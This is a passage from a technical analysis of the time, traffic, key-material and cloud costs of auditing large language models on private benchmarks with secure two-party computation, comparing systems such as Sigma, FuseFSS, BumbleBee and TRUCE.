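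The long-distance link in the table carried 305 megabits per second with a round trip of 60 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues treat such links as the normal case for secure computation, because two machines in one building may have the same operator, who could combine what each machine holds. The online time of 5.72 minutes is much shorter than two parties can achieve alone, but delivering one party's keys for one input over the same link would take almost two hours.

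### Half a terabyte of keys for one question

The abstract of Gupta and colleagues' paper gives only the online times, and the preparation costs are in an appendix. The 255.41 GB of key material is the amount each party receives. Gupta and colleagues define key size as the storage for one key of a pair, and sending 255.41 GB at 9.4 gigabits per second takes exactly the 217.37 seconds they report. The two parties therefore receive 511 GB in total for one question, and a dealer with a single link of that speed would need more than seven minutes to send it all.

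The gigabytes are probably binary, which are 7% larger than decimal gigabytes. When Ma and colleagues reran Sigma on smaller models, the key sizes for nearly all the models were about 1.07 times the original figures. In decimal units, each party's share for Llama2-7B would be 274 GB and the transfer would take 233 seconds.

Further runs of Sigma by Ma and colleagues show how the amount depends on the prompt. LLaMA-7B needed 71.63 GB of key material for 16 tokens, 95.74 GB for 32 and 146.10 GB for 64. The curve through these three points is

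48.2 + 1.44n + 0.0014n² gigabytes for n tokens.

At 128 tokens it gives 255 GB, which matches Gupta and colleagues' figure for Llama2-7B, a model with the same dimensions. A 75-token LAMBADA item would need about 164 GB for each party.

The constant 48.2 GB matches the size of one party's shares of the masks for the weights. At eight bytes for each of the 6.48 billion weights in the blocks, these shares take up 48.25 binary gigabytes. This is further evidence that the published sizes are for one party. The total would be another gigabyte larger if it included the last multiplication, which scores the vocabulary, so the timed runs seem to stop after the final block. An audit would need that multiplication to get a prediction.

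Each party also has to store the keys. A terabyte of main memory holds enough for three inputs of 128 tokens, and any more have to go on disk. To keep up with a 23-second pass, the disks have to deliver 11 GB per second. Huang and colleagues estimated how slow disks would affect BERT-Base when it runs many inputs at once. With a disk that reads 1 GB per second, the system would process inputs at only 12% of its normal online rate, while an array of fast drives at about 10 GB per second would remove nearly all of the slowdown. Reading Llama2-7B's keys for one input from the slower disk would take more than four minutes, longer than transferring them from the dealer.

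### FuseFSS

Ma and colleagues' FuseFSS keeps Sigma's approach but replaces its hand-written protocols for the non-linear functions with a compiler that turns each function into at most two key evaluations. One evaluation performs all the comparisons the function needs, and the other looks up the coefficients of the polynomial for the relevant interval. Ma and colleagues tested both systems on newer graphics processors, one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell for each party.

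| Model | Tokens | Sigma, online | FuseFSS, online | Sigma, keys | FuseFSS, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 6.1 s | 5.6 s | 71.6 GB | 69.0 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 7.7 s | 6.5 s | 95.7 GB | 90.2 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 146.1 GB | 134.2 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 175.4 GB | 160.0 GB |

Most of the difference between FuseFSS's 10.6 seconds and the original 23 comes from shorter prompts and newer hardware, since Sigma needs only 12.5 seconds under the same conditions. The improvement is also smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. On BERT and GPT-style models, FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma and needed 20% to 24% less key material. On the two LLaMA models at 64 tokens, it ran about 1.2 times as fast and needed 8% to 9% less. The compiler shortens only the keys for non-linear functions and rounding, and the masks for the weights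 make up much of the total in a big model. A curve through FuseFSS's three key sizes for LLaMA-7B starts from the same 48 GB.

FuseFSS's online times also depend on a very fast connection. In the BERT-Base test, the two parties exchanged their 0.89 GB in 0.13 seconds, several times faster than Gupta and colleagues' link would allow. Ma and colleagues project that the BERT-Base run would take 3.36 seconds instead of 1.15 on a local network with 1 GB per second and a delay of half a millisecond. They give no such projection for the LLaMA models, but an auditor should expect a pass to take several seconds longer than the table shows.

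Ma and colleagues assume by default that the model's weights are public and only the client's input is secret, but in an audit the weights are secret too. The constant 48 GB suggests that the LLaMA-7B runs did mask the weights. If so, the figures also apply to an audit.

Going by the trend in the table, FuseFSS would take about 10 seconds online to run a 75-token LAMBADA item on LLaMA-7B and would need about 150 GB of keys for each party. The dealer could generate these keys in five or six seconds, but sending them to one party over a 9.4-gigabit link would take more than two minutes. Faster graphics processors would therefore do little to shorten the preparation.

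### What it means to trust the dealer

The dealer knows every mask, and both parties see every masked number. If the dealer gave the company the masks, the company could subtract them from the numbers it had seen and read the test items. The auditor could use the masks to recover all the weights. Leaking one short secret value could be enough, because a dealer can derive all its random numbers from it. The leak could also happen years later, if one party had kept a recording of the audit and somebody broke into the dealer's archive. The dealer therefore has to keep its secrets safe during the audit and destroy them afterwards.

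A dealer requires less trust than an institution that runs the test directly on both sides' data, because the dealer never receives the items or the weights. It can also finish its work and disconnect before the audit begins. A thief who broke in would find only random numbers, which are useless without a recording of the audit.

*ARIANN* (2020), an earlier system of this type, suggests that the dealer would typically be an institution concerned about its reputation. The paper also proposes spot checks, in which the parties open a random sample of the keys to confirm that the dealer made them correctly, and use only the rest. If they open half the keys, a dealer that has spoiled 20 of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. But the dealer must then make and send twice as much key material, about a terabyte per question for Llama2-7B, counting both parties. Spot checks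 also can't detect collusion, because a dealer that secretly passes the masks to one side can still produce flawless keys.

The security of the encrypted option in TRUCE depends on a dealer, because Rajore and colleagues run it with Sigma. They nevertheless describe it as an option in which the participants do not have to trust any entity. A company and an auditor would have to agree on a dealer before the test, and since their interests are opposed, each has reason to suspect one that the other proposes.

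The two parties can also generate the keys themselves with an interactive protocol. This removes the dealer but brings back much of the overhead the dealer was meant to avoid. As *KORD* explains, the parties must jointly compute the correction for each digit of each key without either learning the mask. *KORD* tries to speed this up with a special chip for each party.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) replaces the dealer with a protected module on each party's processor. The two modules verify each other and agree on a secret that neither machine's owner can see. From this secret they derive the same masks, and each module generates its own party's keys and uses them at once, so nobody has to send or store 255 GB of keys. The auditor and the company would have to trust the maker of the modules instead of a dealer, much as they would with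 confidential hardware. The modules handle only random numbers, though, never the items or the weights. A flaw in either module would still expose the masks, and with them everything the parties had exchanged.

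## From one item to a whole benchmark: time, traffic and money

An audit of 5,153 items takes 5,153 forward passes, so the simplest estimate multiplies the figures for one pass by 5,153. For Sigma's online phase with Llama2-7B, this gives

23.09 s × 5,153 = 118,983 s, or 33 hours, and

12.07 GB × 5,153 = 62,197 GB, or 62 TB.

Without encryption, the same machine would finish in about half an hour.

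The 33 hours assume that the dealer has already made and delivered all the keys. Suppose instead that the dealer makes the keys for one item, sends them, and waits for the parties to use them before starting on the next. Each item then takes

20.13 s (making the keys) + 217.37 s (sending them) + 23.09 s (online phase) = 260.59 s,

and the audit takes 1,342,820 seconds, or 15.5 days. Each party receives 255.41 GB × 5,153 = 1,316,128 GB of key material, which is 1.3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), so the dealer sends 2.6 petabytes in all. Even the 15.5 days require a separate 9.4-gigabit link from the dealer to each party. If both deliveries shared one link, the audit would take 28.5 days.

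Overlapping the steps helps only a little. The dealer could send the next item's keys while the parties work on the current item, but delivery would then limit the speed, and 5,153 deliveries of 217 seconds each still take 13 days. Huang and colleagues studied this kind of queue for a small image classifier and found that jobs waited more than 300 seconds for the dealer when too few keys were ready.

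BumbleBee needs no dealer, and its published figures for LLaMA-7B give

7.96 min × 5,153 = 41,018 min, or 28.5 days, and

6.27 GB × 5,153 = 32,309 GB, or 32 TB.

These totals are for 8-token prompts, which are far too short for LAMBADA. A 75-token item probably takes 20 to 75 minutes, so the audit would last 72 to 268 days and send about 300 TB.

| System, model and prompt length | Time for 5,153 items | Traffic between the parties | Key material for each party |
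|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, Llama2-7B, 128 tokens, online phase only | 33 hours | 62 TB | not counted |
| Sigma, Llama2-7B, 128 tokens, with preparation | 15.5 days | 62 TB | 1.3 PB |
| Sigma, Llama2-13B, 128 tokens, online phase only | 54 hours | 97 TB | not counted |
| Sigma, Llama2-13B, 128 tokens, with preparation | 25.9 days | 97 TB | 2.2 PB |
| FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B, 75 tokens, with preparation (estimate) | 8.5 days | about 35 TB | 0.8 PB |
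| BumbleBee, LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 28.5 days | 32 TB | none |
| BumbleBee and successors, 7 billion parameters, 75 tokens (estimate) | 72 to 268 days | about 300 TB | none |
| TRUCE, Llama2-7B, 100 tokens, online phase only | 17.6 hours | 199 TB | not counted |

The FuseFSS row combines the earlier estimates of 10 seconds online and 150 GB of keys per party with delivery at 9.4 gigabits per second. Its traffic figure is based on the assumption that traffic shrinks in proportion to prompt length.

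### Prompt length and other adjustments

An average LAMBADA passage has about 75 tokens. The dealer has to know each item's length before making its keys, and the company can see the length from the size of the tables it works on. An auditor who wants to hide the lengths has to pad every item to the length of the longest, which Gupta and colleagues put at under 180 tokens. If the earlier curve for Sigma's keys holds up to that length, a padded item needs about 353 GB of keys per party, and the audit needs 1.8 petabytes per party. Without padding, the audit needs about 0.85 petabytes per party. The 128-token rows lie between these two totals.

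The Sigma rows leave out the company's masked weights, which total about 39 GB. Sending these weights again for every item would add 200 TB to the online traffic.

The audit's estimated 62 TB of online traffic seems to cover both directions already. Ma and colleagues treat the traffic they measured for Sigma as one party's and double it, which would raise the audit's total to 124 TB. But the long-distance timings that Gupta and colleagues report fit the lower total better. On a 305-megabit link, BERT-tiny, which has two blocks and sends very little data, took about 7 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for rounds. BERT-Base has twelve blocks, so it should wait about 43 seconds, and it took 55. In the other 12 seconds the link can carry about 0.46 GB each way, close to half of the 0.99 GB reported for BERT-Base, which suggests that the reported figure counts both directions.

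### The same audit in TRUCE

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research worked out the cost of this audit in 2024. They ran Sigma's protocol between two cloud machines, each with an H100 graphics processor, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The table shows their results for four models. Airavata is a Hindi language model about the size of Llama2-7B, and VGG16 is an image classifier.

| Model and benchmark | Items | Unencrypted time per item | Encrypted time per item | Encrypted time for all items | Total traffic | Traffic per item |
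|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 1.32 s | 40 minutes | 1,442 GB | 0.79 GB |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 55 minutes | 3,167 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 12.16 s | 16.9 hours | 75,711 GB | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.0530 s | 12.27 s | 17.6 hours | 198,997 GB | 38.6 GB |

The 12.27 seconds for Llama2-7B is about half of Sigma's original 23 seconds, and it was measured with newer processors, a faster link and a shorter input. It cannot include delivering the keys, because a 100-token input needs about 206 GB of key material per party, which would take 69 seconds to send even at 24 gigabits per second. Delivering one party's keys for all 5,153 items at that speed would take about four days, so the complete audit also takes days on this hardware, not 17.6 hours.

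The totals are almost certainly projections. For the unencrypted times, Rajore and colleagues ran ten samples of 100 tokens each and averaged the times, and they describe no other procedure for the encrypted runs. Their traffic for BERT-Base also looks like a 100-token figure multiplied by the number of items. It comes to 0.79 GB per item, which is 80% of what Gupta and colleagues measured with 128 tokens and about right for an input 78% as long.

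The traffic for the two large language models is harder to explain. Llama2-7B and Airavata took nearly the same time per item, but Llama2-7B required 38.6 GB of traffic and Airavata 15.1 GB. Rajore and colleagues give no reason for the gap. Even if the traffic were split equally between the two directions, the extra 23.5 GB would take about four seconds to send, yet the times differ by only a tenth of a second.

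Longer inputs can't be the reason, because at Sigma's rate 38.6 GB corresponds to more than 300 tokens. The company probably didn't resend the masked weights for each item either. Their 39 GB is very close to 38.6 GB, but the weights all travel in one direction, so sending them would take 13 seconds, longer than the entire encrypted pass. Airavata's weights would also take about as much data to send.

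The gap therefore remains unexplained, and at least one of the two traffic figures probably doesn't come from the timed runs. Scaling Sigma's own traffic down to 100 tokens gives roughly 10 GB per item for either model. 62 TB is a better starting point for a budget than 199 TB.

The encrypted run time in seconds is more useful for planning an audit than the slowdown factor, which depends heavily on how well somebody has tuned the unencrypted run. Without encryption, Airavata ran more than six times as fast as Llama2-7B on inputs of the same length, although the two models are about the same size. Their encrypted passes take equally long, so encryption slows Airavata down by a factor of 1,460 and Llama2-7B by a factor of 230.

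### Complete runs under encryption

Lu and colleagues ran benchmarks end to end under encryption, but with much smaller models. They ran BERT-Base, which has about a sixtieth of LLaMA-7B's parameters, on 277 items from RTE, 1,000 from QNLI and 1,043 from CoLA, which are tests of language understanding. They also ran an image classifier on 1,000 images. They stress that they used the real two-party protocols throughout and did not simulate them on unencrypted numbers.

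BumbleBee takes 2.55 minutes and 6.40 GB of traffic to run BERT-Base on a 128-token input. At that length, 1,043 inputs would take 44 hours and 6.7 TB, though shorter sentences would take less. The encrypted scores were fairly close to the ordinary ones. On RTE, they were identical. On CoLA, which is scored by the correlation between answers and labels, the score fell from 0.616 to 0.608, and the image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.6%.

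Gupta and colleagues report that Llama2-7B scores 69.92% on all 5,153 LAMBADA items, but they may not have measured this in a secure run. Their software can run a model either with Sigma's protocols or on unencrypted numbers with the same whole-number arithmetic, and the two methods give bit-for-bit identical outputs. In describing the accuracy test, they don't say which method they used. The unencrypted one is much more likely, because it gives the scores within hours, while a secure run would have used 1.3 petabytes of keys per party for Llama2-7B and another 2.2 petabytes for Llama2-13B.

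This doesn't make the accuracy figure less reliable, since identical outputs produce identical scores. It also lets an auditor rehearse the audit on an open model without encryption and measure how much the rounding affects the score. But neither the rehearsal nor a timing of ten samples can show whether the links, disks and dealer will keep up for two weeks.

A rehearsal would also let the auditor and the company agree on how to mark the answers. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA with their own version of whole-number arithmetic and got 60.9%, against 60.6% for ordinary arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues got 33.3% and 32.5%. The choice of arithmetic changed each team's score by less than one percentage point, but Ma's scores were nearly double Gupta's. The teams may have used different versions of the model, prepared the passages differently or counted different answers as correct.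 If the auditor and the company discovered such a disagreement only after the audit, they might have to run it again with a complete new set of keys.

### When the machines are far apart

All the times so far are for fast links, mostly between nearby machines. On the 305-megabit link that Gupta and colleagues tested, a Llama2-7B pass takes 5.72 minutes online, so 5,153 items take 20.5 days instead of 33 hours.

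Delivering the keys takes far longer. At 305 megabits per second,

255.41 GB × 8 ÷ 0.305 = 6,699 s per item,

and 5,153 items take 34.5 million seconds, or 400 days. That is for one party. A dealer with a single link of this speed would need more than two years to supply both.

On slow links, the dealer therefore loses its advantage over two parties working alone. Lu and colleagues compared Sigma, which uses a dealer, with BumbleBee, which doesn't, on BERT-Base with 128 tokens, counting the delivery of keys to both parties. At 1 gigabit per second, they estimated about 4 minutes and 34.4 GB for Sigma, compared with 2.55 minutes and 6.4 GB for BumbleBee. At 400 megabits per second, Sigma took about 12 minutes and BumbleBee 4.86 minutes. They caution that the two systems ran on different hardware.

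The two approaches are closer for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 75-token item needs about 164 GB of Sigma keys for each party. A dealer with a single 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 44 minutes just to send both parties their keys, while BumbleBee and its successors probably need 20 to 75 minutes for the whole item. Sigma's 33 hours depend on the parties having a much faster connection to the dealer, or a large store of keys that the dealer sent long before.

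The dealer could also send the keys by courier. One party's 1.3 petabytes would fit on 66 disks of 20 TB each. The disks would need guarding on the way, because anyone who copied both parties' keys could work out the masks.

### The bill at cloud prices

Huang and colleagues priced secure inference at the rates of Amazon's cloud service, and their 2026 figures give a rough bill for the audit. They use $0.001 per second, or $3.60 an hour, for a machine with one graphics processor, and $0.02 per gigabyte for data transfer. For Sigma with Llama2-7B and 128-token inputs, the charges are:

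| Charge | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines for the online phase | 118,983 s each | $238 |
| The dealer's machine, making keys | 103,730 s | $104 |
| Online traffic | 62,197 GB | $1,244 |
| Sending key material to the auditor | 1,316,128 GB | $26,323 |
| Sending key material to the company | 1,316,128 GB | $26,323 |
| Total | | $54,232 |

The key material makes up 97% of the total. The online phase costs less than $1,500, including traffic. An ordinary run on one such machine would cost about $2.

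The hourly price of a processor has little effect on the total cost. Sigma's test machines had a terabyte of main memory each, and similar machines, or ones with H100s, probably cost more than $3.60 an hour. But a rate ten times as high would add only about $3,000. At $3.60 an hour, the machines would cost about $4,000 instead of $342 if the parties and the dealer processed the items strictly in sequence and rented all three machines for the full 15.5 days.

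The $0.02 rate per gigabyte is for a dedicated high-speed connection. Sending data over the public internet usually costs more, and at $0.05 per gigabyte, the key material for both parties would cost $132,000 to send. If the published key sizes are in binary units, as seems likely, the quantities of data rise by 7%.

This price is a commercial tariff and has little to do with the cost of the energy needed to move the data. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 joules for sending a gigabyte over a long-distance network. At that rate, sending the 2.6 petabytes of keys would take about 620 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $100 of electricity. Parties with their own lines or a negotiated rate could pay much less than the price in the table.

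Storing the keys also costs money. Huang and colleagues use a rate of $0.000096 per second for 5 TB, so keeping 1.3 petabytes costs each party about $2,200 a day. If the store fills steadily over the 13 days of delivery and empties during the 33 hours of the audit, each party pays about $16,000 for storage, in addition to the cost of the transfer.

A faster link can avoid most of that. Huang and colleagues give a price of $0.0236 per second for a port that carries 50 GB per second, over 40 times as fast as Sigma's test link. The dealer could deliver one item's keys to both parties in about 10 seconds. It makes them in 20 seconds, so it would stay ahead of the online phase, which takes 23 seconds. The audit would finish in about 33 hours instead of weeks, with hardly any stored keys. Three such ports would cost about $8,400 for that time, and each gigabyte of traffic would still cost $0.02.

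At the same rates, running BumbleBee with 8-token prompts costs about $4,900 for two machines over 28.5 days, plus $650 for traffic. With 75-token items, the machines cost between $12,000 and $46,000 and the traffic about $6,000. BumbleBee's machines have no graphics processor, so the real rate may be lower. Sigma's keys for 75-token items would cost about $34,000 for both parties, and FuseFSS's about $31,000. Using a dealer therefore saves much time but not necessarily any money, because the parties pay for data transfer instead of months of computing.

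### Who pays

Cloud providers normally charge the sender for outgoing data. In the bill above, the auditor and the company would each pay about $120 for a machine and $620 for traffic. The dealer would pay nearly $53,000, although it has no interest in the result, so one or both of the others would have to reimburse it.

How the two sides divide that cost affects how far they can trust the dealer, because whoever pays the dealer directly becomes its customer. Splitting the fee equally or paying it through a fund neither side controls would reduce this problem. However, a nonprofit or university auditor may not have $26,000 to contribute for a single score.

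Rajore and colleagues suggest that start-ups could offer private benchmarking as a service, and compare this with the companies that grew up around security certification in the 1990s. The model's owner would probably pay for its own audit, as a firm pays for a certificate. TRUCE is a platform where a model's owner can request a test on a private dataset. The owners of the model and the dataset must both agree to the run, and the result goes on a public leaderboard.

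Running LAMBADA under encryption is not worth the money. It costs $10.50 per item, while a new passage costs $1.24 to write, so an auditor could write eight new test sets for the price of one encrypted run. Encryption is cheaper than replacing the test only when a question costs more than $10.50 to write, and the auditor would have to pay for another encrypted run for each additional company or model version.

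## What running many items at once saves

An auditor has all the test items before the audit starts, and nobody is waiting for the answer to any particular one, so the parties can run many items together as a batch. The whole batch goes through each layer at once, and each message carries the masked numbers for every item. As a result, 128 items take no more rounds than one. The amount of data sent per item stays the same.

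### The projection formula

To project the length of the online phase on a given network, Ma and colleagues add up the same three terms as the earlier formula: computation, traffic ÷ bandwidth, and rounds × delay. They count the data that one party sends and double it to cover both directions, and their delay is a full round trip. In a batch of B items, the first two terms grow B-fold and the third stays the same, so the time per item is

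computation + 2 × traffic ÷ bandwidth + (rounds × delay) ÷ B.

FuseFSS, for example, takes 1.02 seconds of computation to run BERT-Base on a 128-token input, and each party sends 0.891 GB. Ma and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, but their projections imply about 1,116. They project a total of 9.94 seconds on a link with 400 MB per second of bandwidth and a 4-millisecond delay. Computation and traffic account for 5.48 seconds of that total, and the delays from the 1,116 rounds account for the other 4.46.

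Suppose the two machines are far apart, with a fast link of 1 GB per second and a delay of 70 milliseconds:

| Term | One item | Batch of 128 | Per item in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.0 s | 131 s | 1.0 s |
| Traffic | 1.8 s | 228 s | 1.8 s |
| Rounds | 78.1 s | 78 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 80.9 s | 437 s | 3.4 s |

A single item spends nearly all its time waiting for messages, so the batch is 24 times as fast per item. On the link with a 4-millisecond delay, the same batch would only cut the time per item from 9.9 to 5.5 seconds.

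Preparation reduces the gain further, because batching doesn't shorten preparation time. Each item needs 13.7 GB of key material per party, which takes a second to generate and almost 14 seconds to deliver at 1 GB per second. With preparation included, batching cuts the time per item from 96 seconds to 18, roughly a fivefold gain.

### When computation gets cheaper too

The example assumes that 128 items take 128 times as much computing time as one. For small models the multiple is lower, because one item leaves most of a graphics processor idle. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this effect on a model with 800,000 parameters that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The two parties used function secret sharing and exchanged real messages over a 1-gigabit link with a round trip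 of half a millisecond.

| Batch size | Time per item | Communication | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67.8 ms | 10.6 ms | 56.9 ms |
| 64 | 20.9 ms | 8.9 ms | 12.0 ms |
| 256 | 11.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 512 | 10.0 ms | 8.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 1,024 | 9.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

Running many items at once cut computation per item by a factor of more than 60, but communication per item soon stopped falling. Each party sends about half a megabyte per item, and at 1 gigabit per second the two transfers take 8.1 milliseconds on the shared link, which neither a larger batch nor a faster processor can reduce.

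Pentyala and colleagues settled on batches of 512. Doubling the batch made the online phase only 5% faster, but it doubled the memory needed and raised the dealer's key-generation time from 78 seconds to 176. Even at 512, generating the keys took 15 times as long per item as the online phase.

Running many items at once would save little with a 7-billion-parameter model. For a single 128-token item, one block of Llama2-7B already applies its activation function to 1.4 million numbers at once. The largest layer in the drug model makes 3,648 comparisons per item, so it would need a batch of almost 400 items to give the processor a similar number of operations.

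### Five networks and four models

Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of batch sizes. They tested two image classifiers and two language models, the largest of which was BERT-Base with 110 million parameters. They used Sigma for function secret sharing on the language models, its predecessor Orca for function secret sharing on the classifiers, and an optimized version of CrypTen for ordinary secret sharing. They ran both parties on one machine, counted the rounds, measured the size of the messages, and calculated how long each run would take on each of five networks.

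The table gives seconds per item for BERT-Base, first for a single item and then for a batch of 128. The batch figures come from rounded throughputs, so some are slightly higher than the single-item ones.

| Network | Delay | Bandwidth | CrypTen, with preparation | Sigma, online | Sigma, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, typical | 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 9.1 → 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.0 | 24 → 25 |
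| Local, fast | 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 5.3 → 2.2 | 1.3 → 1.1 | 5.9 → 5.6 |
| Long-distance, slow | 70 ms | 0.07 GB/s | 243 → 59 | 47 → 14 | 301 → about 330 |
| Long-distance, medium | 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 187 → 7.1 | 34 → 2.3 | 55 → 24 |
| Long-distance, fast | 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 183 → 3.6 | 33 → 1.3 | 38 → 5.9 |

On the fast long-distance link, batching raised throughput 51-fold for CrypTen and 25-fold for Sigma's online phase. CrypTen gains more because it needs more rounds of communication. With preparation included, Sigma's gain was 6.4-fold on that link and a little over twofold on the medium link. Sigma gained nothing on the slow link, because delivering the keys takes up almost all the time.

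Batching also changes which system is faster. For a single item with preparation included, Sigma is faster than CrypTen on the medium and fast long-distance links. In batches of 128, CrypTen is faster on all five networks. An audit has to include the preparation and can use large batches, so CrypTen, the older method, looks like the better choice for a model of this size. However, the original CrypTen has the insecure rounding and the Llama2 memory problems that Gupta and colleagues describe.

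Fully homomorphic encryption doesn't benefit from batching in this comparison. Huang and colleagues always ran it on one item at a time, because a single item already fills the graphics processor's memory. The largest layer of BERT-Base alone would need 112 GB, so they estimated that layer's time from smaller ones. Batching therefore removes the method's advantage over CrypTen on the slow long-distance link, where CrypTen drops to 59 seconds per item and fully homomorphic encryption stays at 149.

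The gain from batching shrinks as models grow. These are the gains on the fast long-distance link:

| Model | Parameters | CrypTen, online | Function secret sharing, online | Function secret sharing, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (images) | 0.27 million | about 108× | about 104× | about 70× |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.6 million | 29× | 16× | 4.3× |
| BERT-Tiny (language) | 4.4 million | about 86× | about 78× | about 29× |
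| BERT-Base (language) | 110 million | 51× | 25× | 6.4× |

A larger model does more computing and sends more data in each round, so waiting makes up a smaller part of its total time.

### The bill, the energy and the key store

Batching reduces running time much more than it reduces the bill, because the bill depends mainly on total traffic. A faster long-distance connection can raise the bill, because the provider also charges for the port. In the earlier bill for Llama2-7B, all the machine time was $342 of $54,232, so batching could save less than 1%.

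Waiting also uses electricity. An idle machine draws about 30 watts, according to Huang and colleagues' power figures. In the FuseFSS example, each machine would use about 2,300 joules waiting for messages and about 300 joules computing when it processes a single item. A batch of 128 reduces the waiting energy to 18 joules per item. Even with large batches, waiting could still take up nearly half of CrypTen's energy for the two smallest models. CrypTen still used the least energy of the three approaches. Fully homomorphic encryption used the most in nearly every setting, except on the slow long-distance link, where delivering keys for function secret sharing used even more.

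Large batches also use up stored keys quickly. Huang and colleagues found the long waits for the dealer in a simulation of 200 jobs on the slow long-distance link. Each job was a batch of 128 images for ResNet-20, and the jobs arrived at random, ten seconds apart on average. Together they needed about 3.8 TB of keys, so a much smaller store soon ran out.

In an audit the number of items is fixed, so the parties can avoid such delays by storing enough keys before they start.

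### What carries over to LLaMA scale

BERT-Base has about a sixtieth of Llama2-7B's parameters, so its 51-fold and 25-fold gains don't carry over to the larger model. Batching still spreads the waiting time across items, but it doesn't reduce the traffic or the single-use keys each item needs. How much this saves for Llama2-7B depends on how long the parties wait during a single pass, which can be estimated from the timings Gupta and colleagues report.

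On the 305-megabit link with a 60-millisecond delay, a pass takes 343 seconds. Sending about 6 GB in each direction takes 158 seconds and computation takes about 18, which leaves about 167 seconds of waiting for rounds to complete. Scaling BERT-tiny's waiting time by the number of blocks gives a lower estimate of 115 seconds. At 60 milliseconds per round, these estimates imply that a pass takes between about 1,900 and 2,800 rounds.

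A large batch would remove nearly all of this waiting and cut the online time to between 176 and 228 seconds per item, so the online phase of the audit would take 10 to 14 days instead of 20.5. But delivering one party's keys over the same link takes almost two hours per item, so batching saves only about 2% of the total time once preparation is included.

On the fast local link, the same rounds take only about 0.1 seconds of a 23-second pass, so batching would hardly shorten the 33-hour online phase.

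The gain would be largest on a fast long-distance link like Huang and colleagues'. There, a batch of 128 could speed up Llama2-7B's online phase by a factor of 8 to 11, or preparation and the online phase together by a factor of 4 to 5.

BumbleBee, which needs no dealer, probably also gains little from running many items at once. In the earlier timings for Vicuna-7B, about 5.5 seconds per block didn't depend on the number of tokens. A 75-token item would take an estimated 35 seconds per block, so sharing that fixed time among many items would save at most a sixth.

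### How large a batch can be

A batch of 128 items for Llama2-7B needs

255.41 GB × 128 = 32,692 GB,

or about 33 TB of key material per party, less whatever the items can share. Main memory holds the keys for only three items, so the rest would have to come from disk. An array that reads 10 GB per second would need 54 minutes to read all 33 TB, slightly longer than the 49 minutes that 128 passes take online. A disk that reads 1 GB per second would need nine hours.

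Graphics memory is a tighter limit. The batch goes through the model one block at a time, but one block's keys for 128 items take up about a terabyte, far more than the 46 GB on Sigma's graphics processors. The program would have to load the keys in small parts, discarding each part after use, while still combining the results into one message per round. Pentyala and colleagues' program uses a simpler method, splitting a long list of inputs into batches and holding all of a batch's keys in graphics memory, but Llama2-7B's keys for even one item would not fit.

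Fortunately, the parties don't need 128 items to get most of the benefit. A batch of B items removes a share of 1 − 1/B of the waiting:

| Batch size | Waiting removed | Llama2-7B keys per party |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0.8 TB |
| 8 | 87.5% | 2.0 TB |
| 16 | 94% | 4.1 TB |
| 128 | 99% | 33 TB |

For Llama2-7B on the 305-megabit link, a batch of 8 would leave only 14 to 21 seconds of waiting per item, so larger batches would save little more time. BERT-Base needs larger batches on a long-distance link because each item involves so little other work.

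Items in the same batch must also be the same length, unless the program can handle mixed lengths. The auditor can group passages of similar length to limit padding, but the company then learns roughly how long they are.

The parties can also overlap two batches, computing on one while the other's messages are in transit. In the FuseFSS example, this could at best reduce the time per batch from 437 seconds to 228, the time the traffic takes. Huang and colleagues caution that overlapping helps less on slow networks, where there isn't enough computing to fill the waiting time.

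### Many pairs of machines

Test items don't depend on each other, so the auditor and the company can also divide them among several pairs of machines, with one machine from each side in every pair. With ten pairs, the online phase of the Llama2-7B audit would take 3.3 hours instead of 33.

However, each additional pair needs roughly one more dealer machine, because generating an item's keys takes nearly as long as the online phase. Delivering the keys takes even longer, so each machine would need nine or ten 9.4-gigabit links to stay busy. With one link per machine, ten pairs would finish the whole audit in about 37 hours, compared with 15.5 days for one pair.

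Each pair also needs its own bandwidth. Ten pairs sharing a line that one pair already fills will finish no sooner than one pair would alone. But if long delays leave the line idle most of the time, several pairs can share it and use the idle time, much as a batch does.

Additional pairs shorten the audit but don't make it cheaper. Ten machines running for 3.3 hours cost the same as one running for 33, and the traffic and key material stay the same, so the bill is still about $54,000. Batching can reduce the machine time itself. On the 305-megabit link, two machines would cost about $3,500 for the 20.5-day online phase, and batching would lower this to between $1,800 and $2,400.

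Running pairs of machines in parallel helps BumbleBee most, because it has no dealer to slow it down. With 75-token items, one pair would take 72 to 268 days to complete the audit, while a hundred pairs, each with its own 1-gigabit link, would take about one to three days. The cost would still be roughly $18,000 to $52,000, but the company would have to keep its weights secure on a hundred machines.

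## What preparation can be shared across items

Single-use keys account for most of the time and money in the Llama2-7B audit, and batching doesn't change that. Papers on secure inference often call preparation "amortized", which can mean three things. One of them saves nothing, although the word suggests that each key costs less in a large audit.

Shared preparation can mean three things, and only the last two reduce the total work. First, the dealer can make the keys earlier, such as in the weeks before the audit. The online phase then looks short, but the dealer still makes and sends the same amount of material, and the parties also have to store it. Second, the parties can do some work once for all the items, as when the company sends its masked weights a single time. Third, single-use material can take less work to produce, for example because each party expands it from a short seed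 on its own machine.

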